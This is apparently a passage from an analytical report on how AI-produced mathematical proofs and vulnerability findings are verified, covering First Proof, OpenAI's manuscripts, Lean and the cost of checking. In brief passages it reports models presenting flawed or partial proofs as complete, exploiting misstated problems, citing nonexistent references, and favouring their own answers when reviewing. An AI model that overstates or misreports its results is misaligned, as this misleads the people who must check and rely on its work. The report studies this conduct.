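A solution's tone did not reliably indicate its quality. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4 included a clear statement that the problem was not fully solved, but ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 was presented as a complete proof. Momus's answer to Problem 9 was labeled partial at the start, but much of it read as if it were complete. The confident tone of ChatGPT's answer may be partly due to OpenAI's prompt, which included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved".

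The contributors described how they found such errors in the February answers. Mohammed Abouzaid's question was whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. The best AI proofs smoothed it near each corner and each edge, then joined the pieces. They did not discuss whether the choices made in each place were compatible, so Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap, but in one proof he found it only after a careful reading. The model had assumed that it could surround the corners and the edges with regions that do not overlap, but they must overlap because every edge ends at a corner.

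Shmuel Weinberger could likewise tell from their assumptions that the proofs for his question were wrong, because he knew of published examples that satisfied all of these assumptions but not the conclusion. He then traced the error to a false lemma about maps that leave no point fixed. The lemma requires a certain number to be zero for such maps, but the number is −1 for the map that slides an infinite line along itself, which moves every point.

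Abouzaid and Weinberger had already solved these problems and knew which parts were hard. Referees who check a proof of an unsolved problem have less to guide them, so they will probably need more time than First Proof's referees did.

Correct proofs can also be slow to read. One referee described UCLA's proof for Problem 6 as technically flawless but "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because its arguments were tangled and unmotivated. None of the answers to Problems 2 and 7 included a figure, though mathematicians in those areas rely on figures. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports similar feedback from mathematicians who gave the system 30 of their own problems. They said some write-ups had promising content but did not read like a polished paper.

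### The October round

The third round gave systems a reason to withhold doubtful proofs. According to First Proof (2026), 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. If a correct proof earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a system raises its expected score by submitting a proof only if the proof is more likely right than wrong.

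First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their models. A solution counted as correct if its referees gave it an average of at least 0.5:

| System | Main model | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

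*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege submitted only five proofs. Three were correct, so holding back half its answers did not give it a higher true-positive rate than GPT-6 Astra, which had seven correct out of ten. MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone, so adding a harness does not always improve results.

First Proof credits ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model with two more correct answers each than in June. ProofCouncil's figure apparently counts the missing Problem 6 as solved, since only six of its June proofs had passed. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. By chance alone, a system that solves 60% of such problems would gain at least two correct answers from one set of ten to the next about a quarter of the time. GPT-6 Astra did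 cost less to run, at $36 compared with $117 for its predecessor.

The separate scores show weaknesses that a single grade had partly hidden. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four solutions, but its average exposition score was negative on about a third.

Kimi K3 was the only open-weight model in the test. Every solution that Humanize produced with it contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models lag much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months that Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. With only one such entrant, however, it's unclear how much of the weakness came from the model and how much from the harness. First Proof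 plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

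## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

First Proof brought 30 referees together for two days to grade 39 proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, all produced by a model it had not released. No panel could referee that many manuscripts quickly, so much of the confidence in them depends on the proof checker Lean, which has checked only some of the results.

### The October release

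In *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families, one for each problem on which it reported a solution or progress. In September, the same model had produced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the computing for that proof cost millions of dollars. Nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

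One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver at the edges of this range, which narrows to nothing. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the range. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call the result unprecedented. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, which they take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The only other result produced outside that procedure was a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry.

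### Why 372 of 4,000 is not a success rate

The 372 problems are 9.3% of the 4,000, but they include partial results. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. If only full solutions count, the model solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the 4,000. That figure relies on OpenAI's own report, which came before outside mathematicians had examined most of the solutions.

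The percentage also depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were. Leech and colleagues contrast it with the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier, but harder problems would lower the rate even if the model had not gotten worse. Some of the 4,000 may also have no solution in the form requested, as Epoch AI suspects of some of its own open problems.

A total does not identify the problems the model failed, which another evaluator would need to know to give a second model the same test. OpenAI also did not separate, in its announcement, the problems the model left unanswered from those where its proof was rejected. Without the number of rejected proofs, nobody can calculate a true-positive rate.

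The three-hour average has a similar limitation because it leaves out the failures. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each of the 4,000 problems cost that much, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per reported result.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean appeared in 2013. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses it mainly because of Mathlib, its large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. A very small theorem looks like this:

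```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is one word, `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which is used when two sides are equal by definition. Lean defines each whole number after zero as the successor of the one before it, and it defines addition by two rules: adding zero changes nothing, and adding the successor of a number gives the successor of the sum. Lean applies these rules to 2 + 2 until it reaches 4, which matches the other side, so it accepts the theorem. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, Lean rejects the proof.

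Lean checks a research proof of many thousands of lines the same way it checks a short one. Each step has to follow from definitions, the theorem's assumptions or results that Lean has already accepted. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on whether anyone understands it.

Lean also accepts this theorem:

```
theorem two_sub_three : 2 - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

The proof is correct. By default, Lean treats these numerals as natural numbers, which have no negatives, and defines subtraction on them to give zero whenever the result would otherwise be negative. A reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would think Lean had accepted a false statement. Lean has verified the proof of the formal statement, but the reader still has to work out what the statement means.

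An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will still process the file, with a warning. Lean itself can have bugs, and in 2026 its developers dealt with one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a proof of something false. Somebody also has to run the check. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have proved something in Lean, recommends putting the code in a project that records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that others can compile it, and making sure that Lean is really checking the proof.

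Compiling a large project can be hard. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena Project, describes its author's attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of code. His own machine ran out of memory, and he could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

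### Does the formal statement match the paper?

Xena puts this question first and illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, since a false statement can be well formed.

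Nobody could prove this version, so trying to prove it would reveal the mistake. But a model could easily disprove it, and Lean would accept the disproof. Someone who read only the theorem's name would believe that Fermat's Last Theorem was false. Misstatements are therefore more dangerous for counterexamples, which make up 78 of OpenAI's 372 results. Aletheia's answers to misstated Erdős problems show that models do exploit such errors, whether or not the proof is in Lean.

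How much a reader has to check varies enormously:

| Formal statement | Code to understand, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's result on the zeta function | 9 lines |
| Axiom's classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| The Hodge conjecture, in a proposed addition to Google DeepMind's collection | More than 10,000 lines |

The zeta function is already in Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misleading statement there. An outsider has also rechecked the proof. For this result, the match between paper and code is about as secure as it can be.

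Axiom's theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. It relies on an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no regular family. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because the real group would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof of it could pass. It is weaker evidence that no definition is too loose, since a list that admits too much is easier to prove complete.

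Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) responded to OpenAI's release in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warning against haste. All seven support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they expect a careless one to waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. One reason for concern is that a wrong definition in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it.

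The Lean code can also be correct but prove less than the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper reports a proof, in all dimensions, of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena calls that an impressive achievement, but it isn't the full conjecture. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formal proofs.

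The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers contain broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces.

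### 42% or 45%

Two figures are in circulation for the share of the October release that Lean has checked. Leech and colleagues write that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, while Xena writes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The figures use different denominators and different standards:

| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main results with a complete Lean proof | About 156 of 372 | 42% |
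| Papers with some Lean code | About 325 of 722 | 45% |
| Theorems with Lean code that states the paper's main theorem | About 252 of 290 | 87% |

Xena's numbers are not fully consistent, because 290 is only 40% of 722. Some of the code may correspond to more than one paper. If each of the 252 theorems belongs to a different paper, Lean has checked the main theorem of about 35% of the papers. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs, so these shares may rise.

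None of these figures measures the share of results that someone has fully confirmed. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that many of the papers had still not undergone all the necessary tests. The author had no reason to expect failures, and anyone with the skill and the computers can run the remaining tests.

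### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two used. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated September 18, so it had apparently been at OpenAI for more than two weeks before the release.

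OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts at the same time. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an updated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would fix errors promptly where it could and withdraw papers where it could not. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

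Xena still counted three withdrawals on November 12, or 0.4% of the papers. These are the papers in which someone found an error too serious to repair, so the share can be low either because the papers are good or because few people have read them closely. One mathematician who had worked on the Navier-Stokes equations doubted that OpenAI had properly checked all the results. OpenAI itself warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

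None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is almost no evidence that Lean caught the errors in the others, because the three withdrawals count as only one data point. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code and withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean, three independent withdrawals would all fall among those papers 17% of the time, but a single error would do so 55% of the time. The reason to trust a proof in Lean is that Lean has checked every step.

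### Counting linked papers

Counting papers instead of problems gives more weight to fields with more papers per problem. By Fortnow's count, the release has 73 papers on 40 problems in theoretical computer science and 50 papers on 37 problems in combinatorics.

Even when counted by problem, the results may not be independent, because a solution to one problem may rely on a solution to another. For example, the release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions (Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers). The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being right, the final proof would have about an 86% chance of holding as written.

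Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result, which has been checked in Lean. That check also increases confidence in the papers that cite it, whereas an error in a shared result can undermine several papers at once.

These links also affect how well an evaluator can estimate the error rate from a sample. Suppose referees read 30 papers and find no fatal error. If the papers are independent, the referees can rule out a true error rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. If the papers form ten groups of three, and each group is either all sound or all fatally flawed, the referees have only ten independent tests and can rule out only a rate above about 26%. An evaluator would do better to map which results depend on which, then sample from separate groups.

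### The ten results of August

OpenAI had made a smaller release on August 1, with solutions by an internal version of its Astra model to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least a decade. One of the ten results settled two Erdős problems, 146 and 180. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript with Lean proofs of all ten results, and that the code contained no `sorry`. Every August result therefore had a formal proof on the day of release, compared with fewer than half of the October results.

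Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say in its August release how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The ten successes could have come from a list of ten problems or a thousand. The October release had many more unchecked proofs, but it did include the number of problems attempted.

People also disagree about what the August search cost. Willison understood OpenAI to mean that it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which says the "total number of tokens" needed for these problems cost roughly $2,000. If that total covers all ten problems, the average is about $200 per problem. Either way, the figure covers only finding the solutions, not writing them up or formalizing them in Lean.

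The release also raised the question of who should get credit for the proofs. The model produced the mathematical arguments, and people at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with its help and worked on the Lean versions. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work. OpenAI still accepts responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

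Authorship of a paper normally brings both credit and responsibility. OpenAI separates them here, which is reasonable because a model can't take responsibility for an error. But this doesn't settle how much credit belongs to the mathematicians whose methods the model used. Verification in Lean can't settle this either, because a formal proof is equally valid whether or not its main idea came from someone else's paper. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its papers needed better citations and promised to improve them in future releases.

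### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel it had helped assemble. The group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, collected views from hundreds of researchers and issued guidelines for AI companies on September 29, a week before the October release.

| The group's request | OpenAI's response in October |
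|---|---|
| Publish the prompts behind each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Publish the time and computing cost of each result | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, with an average of about three hours |
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Declined |

OpenAI also supplied material that helps outsiders check the work, including the number of problems attempted, a public record of every earlier version of each paper, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these heavily condensed summaries "reasoning traces". The summaries are of limited use for judging novelty. A reader might search a full record for signs that the model had recalled a published argument, but a summary can omit those signs.

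The group objects that private models risk creating "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), some mathematicians also question whether they can build on the results without access to the model. OpenAI replied that testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences was important for developing tools to advance those fields, and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

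A company has to test a model before releasing it, and unsolved problems are a demanding test. But outsiders can't repeat a test on a model they can't use, so they can't find out how often it would solve the same problem again. Once OpenAI has published its solutions, other researchers also can't use those problems to test whether later models can make discoveries.

On October 7, a group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI said that nobody in the field had asked for OpenAI's work, and that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power. The group urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, and Tao reposted its statement.

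## Who does the checking and what it costs

In each of the eight cases, a program or a group of experts settles part of the matter, and people still have to judge the rest:

| Case | Who confirms, and how | What a confirmation establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety bugs found by Claude models | A crash detector runs the reported input | The program accesses forbidden memory | Severity, novelty, whether an attacker can reach the bug |
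| Anthropic's ledger | Outside security firms reproduce the bug | The bug is real | Whether it is new and whether maintainers call it a vulnerability |
| curl | The project's security team reads the report and the code | The bug meets curl's definition of a vulnerability | Borderline cases, which anyone can now contest |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Programs run the submitted inputs and patches | The input triggers a flaw, or the patch stops it | Which crashes have the same cause |
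| Erdős problems | Mathematicians read the proof and search the literature | The proof is correct and nobody has found an earlier one | Whether it answers the intended question |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | A program written for the problem, then a mathematician | The answer passes the program's tests | Whether a general proof exists, and who gets credit |
| First Proof | Two or three specialists read each proof | The proof is correct or easy to repair | Originality and importance |
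| OpenAI's manuscripts | Lean, for fewer than half of the results | The formal statement is true | Whether it matches the paper, and whether it is new |

### The cost of one confirmed finding

Suppose a candidate costs *g* to produce and *v* to check, and checkers confirm a share *p* of the candidates. Each confirmed finding then costs

(*g* + *v*) / *p*,

because somebody also has to pay for producing and checking the candidates that fail. If *g* is $20 and *v* is $400 (both invented), a confirmed finding costs about $467 when *p* is 0.9 and $4,200 when *p* is 0.1.

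With these values, checking makes up 95% of the cost. A model that produced candidates for free would lower the $467 only to $444, while an automatic checker that cost $1 per candidate would lower it to $23.

The cost also depends on what counts as confirmed. Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl in one email. Stenberg and his team accepted 41 as real defects but only five as vulnerabilities. At the same invented prices, the batch would have cost $461 per defect and $3,780 per vulnerability.

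The formula leaves out the work that follows a confirmation. Anthropic reported in May that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average, though this is probably elapsed time rather than hours of work.

### Which of these figures are public

Developers often publish something close to *g*. For example, Carlini and colleagues reported spending less than $20 per run on OpenBSD. The share *p* is public for Anthropic's ledger, curl and First Proof, although each defines confirmation differently. The cost of checking, *v*, is rarely public. Anthropic wrote in May that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the limit on progress, but it didn't say how much verification costs.

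The curl project has published the hours it spends on checking, not the money. In 2025, each report took the team 1.5 to 12 hours. The project closed its bounty after the share of useful reports fell below one in twenty, according to the summary of a talk by Stenberg in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. At one in twenty, the team spent 30 to 240 hours checking reports for each genuine vulnerability. At the rate of 15% to 16% that Stenberg gave in April 2026, the same time per report would mean roughly 10 to 80 hours, though the newer reports are longer and may take more time to read.

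First Proof's June round comes closest to supplying all three quantities. The four systems cost $9,116 to run, or about $234 for each of their 39 solutions. If all 30 referees worked both days, together they spent about three and a half working days on refereeing for each of the 17 proofs that passed. The organisers have not said how much they paid the referees. At an invented rate of $500 a day, each passing proof would have cost about $2,300, more than three quarters of it for refereeing. Cheaper models would hardly change this. GPT-6 Astra's run in October cost $81 less than its predecessor's in June, or about $8 less per answer.

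DARPA contrasts the AI Cyber Challenge's average of $152 per success with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is uneven because a company usually pays a bounty after its staff have confirmed that a report is new and matters to them, while DARPA's figure covers only computing and language models. It leaves out the work of planting the flaws and building the tests, which made automatic checking possible.

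### Two famous results

Similarly famous results can take vastly different amounts of effort to check. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry, was false. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its headline from his post.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near a point. If it is never zero, two points very close together can't land in the same place. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points can land in the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses the first. The counterexample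 sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reader can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in two steps. The first is to substitute the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) into the map. Both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The second is to calculate its Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this "an extremely quick verification". He also thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, since more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to vanish. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle,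 a proof checker comparable to Lean. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement, and Lean versions appeared the same day.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, took more work to check. Erdős had conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than *n*. A single arrangement of points can't refute a claim about growth, so the model proved that there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. A checker has to follow the whole proof, which requires knowing algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry of the original question.

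Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder, but their separate comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) suggest that they did not all check it to the same extent. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, writes that he lacks the background to assess it in detail. Victor Wang thinks that the checking went fairly smoothly because the final version is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

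None of the experts who checked the model's proof says how many hours the work took, but Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if they had looked for a counterexample themselves, they would have found one in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the proof. If she is right, the model saved them little time, although she adds that nobody would have had a reason to bring them together without its proof. Besides checking the argument, the group simplified it and made it more general.

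### Models as reviewers

If experts' time is the main cost, an obvious way to save money is to have a model review the candidates first. Nie and colleagues tested this in UQ, their project on unanswered Stack Exchange questions. They reasoned that a model may be able to judge an answer to a question it can't solve. On a set of very hard exam questions, OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% correctly but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those answers were wrong and a reviewer that rejected every one would have scored higher.

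The team then tried many combinations of prompts, repeated judgements and votes. The one whose approved answers were most often correct required two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to approve an answer at every stage of a three-stage check. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 500 | 65 | 13% |
| Approved by both models | 40 | 16 | 40% |

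At the invented prices used earlier, expert checking would cost about $3,230 per correct answer if experts checked all 500 answers, and about $1,630 if they checked only the 40 approved ones, not counting the cost of running the reviewing models. The review roughly halves the cost per correct answer but discards 49 of the 65 correct answers. That may suit someone who wants a few confirmed findings cheaply, but not someone who wants to know how many correct answers a model produced.

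The review did worse on the unsolved questions themselves. It passed at least one model's answer on 144 of the 500. People were able to check 91 of these questions and found correct answers to ten, or 11%. The wrong answers often cited references that do not exist, which the reviewing model had not caught. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

Bianchi and colleagues got a much higher rate from GPT-5 later that year, when people confirmed 83% of the mistakes it had flagged in AI papers. But its task was easier to get right. A reviewer can confirm a mistake by examining one place in a paper, but has to rule out mistakes everywhere to confirm a proof. GPT-5 also missed 40% of the mistakes the researchers had inserted, so when it flagged nothing in a paper, that was not good evidence that the paper was sound.

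The checker was more useful for deciding what people should read first. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, people considered 86 potentially substantive and the checker marked 76 that way. They agreed on 62, so someone who read only the checker's 76 would have seen 72% of the 86.

### Why a reviewing model may share the finder's mistakes

A second opinion helps most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the finder. Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of false candidates. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce this to 9% if their mistakes were independent, but would leave it at 30% if they made exactly the same mistakes.

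Two copies of one model have the same training. If the model has learned a false version of a theorem, it may use it in a proof and then accept it in review. If it can't identify which attacks a program should withstand, it will probably misjudge a bug both when reporting it and when reviewing the report. A model that checks its own draft also removes the errors it can recognise, leaving the ones it judges correct. A model from another company may help, but companies train their models on much of the same public text.

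Two cases fit this explanation. Mythos Preview checked its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl twice, and the curl team accepted one. Of the 200 gradeable answers that passed Aletheia's own verifier, 137 were wrong. Neither case proves shared mistakes, because the task may simply have been too hard for the reviewer.

Nie and colleagues have more direct evidence. With simple prompts, OpenAI's models overrated the answers of other OpenAI models, Gemini clearly favoured its own, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model's answers. A three-stage check with o3 removed most of this bias, and 31% of the answers it approved were correct. Extending the check to five stages did not help, as only 26% were correct. When a model from another company was added, 40% were correct. Each version approved only 40 to 71 answers, so chance could explain these differences.

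In mathematics, having models check each other's work has had mixed results. In First Proof's February round, outside groups built networks of models that looked for each other's mistakes, but the networks solved only one problem beyond the two that public models had solved alone, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Later in the year, ProofCouncil did better than its main model alone, so such checking may help more when the models are stronger.

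### Reproducers, samples and submission limits

Another way to save effort is to require evidence that a crash detector or a proof checker can test, since these programs don't rely on a language model's judgment. Carlini and colleagues had their model supply a reproducer, an input that demonstrates the flaw, with every report. Producing a candidate then takes more work, but the reproducer can save the person checking it hours of reading. Mozilla's experience with test cases also suggests that they save effort, though how much is unknown. A reproducer doesn't prevent duplicates, and it helps little with logic errors.

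Checkers can also examine a sample. If a model reports 1,000 candidates, checking them all costs $400,000 at the invented price, while checking 100 costs $40,000. If 90 of the 100 prove correct, the rate for the whole set is probably within about six percentage points of 90%, which is precise enough for measuring a model. This estimate requires a random sample, which Anthropic's 198 severity ratings from April probably were not. Sampling also doesn't show which of the other 900 candidates are false, so a maintainer who receives one still has to check it.

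Another approach is to limit how much each person can submit. arXiv is a free server where researchers post papers, usually before journal review. Its volunteer moderators screen the papers but do not referee them. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv temporarily limited everyone to two submissions a month while it works out better rules and improves its moderation tools.

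At that rate, one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time, not on how much science people do. She also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. This penalizes authors whose good papers are wrongly rejected, but it also gives authors a reason to hold back doubtful work. The cap's main weakness as a filter is that it restricts a careful author with three good papers more than a careless one with two bad ones.

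### Too few people who can check

Checking requires experts, and money alone doesn't produce more of them. Nie and colleagues left 53 of UQ's 144 questions unchecked, saying that verifying every answer was beyond their scope and expertise. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Litt writes that his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has very few practitioners, so arguably every problem in it gets too little attention. A proof that combines two such fields may have only a few qualified readers.

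Demand for reviewers is also growing in AI research. Bianchi and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, and they describe reviewers' workloads as overwhelming.

AI proofs can take experts longer to check because the errors are unfamiliar. Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that the models make mistakes no person who understood the terminology would make. Litt said the February attempts at First Proof's questions included "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with perhaps eight solutions. He warned that mathematical institutions were not adapting to what was coming. Wood expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

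### When the finder doesn't pay for the check

The person who produces a candidate usually pays the cost of generating it, *g*, while a maintainer or referee bears the cost of checking it, *v*. Suppose a confirmed report earns its finder $1,000, with the same invented costs of $20 for *g* and $400 for *v*. The finder profits on average if more than 2% of the reports are correct. At 2%, checkers do $20,000 worth of work for each confirmed report. Publicity can have the same effect as a cash reward, so ending a bounty doesn't completely remove the incentive to submit reports.

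First Proof raised money to support its referees, and Anthropic pays security firms to examine some findings before it reports them. But most of the reports Anthropic has sent to maintainers skipped that review, so the maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check them. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that bad reports, from people as well as AI, were exhausting his team. Good reports have not reduced his workload. Willison (2026) quotes a later post in which Stenberg says he is working more than ever and that his wife has voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

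Companies that scan their own code pay for the work themselves and can assign staff to it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two counts cover different kinds of flaw, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

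In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations to open-source security organisations. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Organisations can use the credits to automate scanning and patching, which may save maintainers some work, but the credits can't pay maintainers for the hours they spend deciding whether a report is right.

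## Comparing models that found different things

Comparing two models by counting their confirmed findings can be misleading, though it is the easiest method. Mozilla credited an early version of Mythos Preview with 271 bugs in one release of Firefox. A few weeks later, curl's team accepted one vulnerability from the model's report on curl. If two different models had produced these counts, a reader might have thought one of them vastly better. But Firefox is a much larger program, Mozilla used a search system that its engineers had built for the purpose, and the two projects define a vulnerability differently.

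The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a strong model has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw in each run, and a weak model has a 0.1% chance. The strong model has a 63% chance of finding the flaw in 100 runs, but the weak one has a 95% chance in 3,000 runs.

Counting findings also gives each one the same weight, so AISLE's six low-severity vulnerabilities in curl outweigh the one high-severity flaw that Anthropic's scanner found.

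### The same targets and a scale of severity

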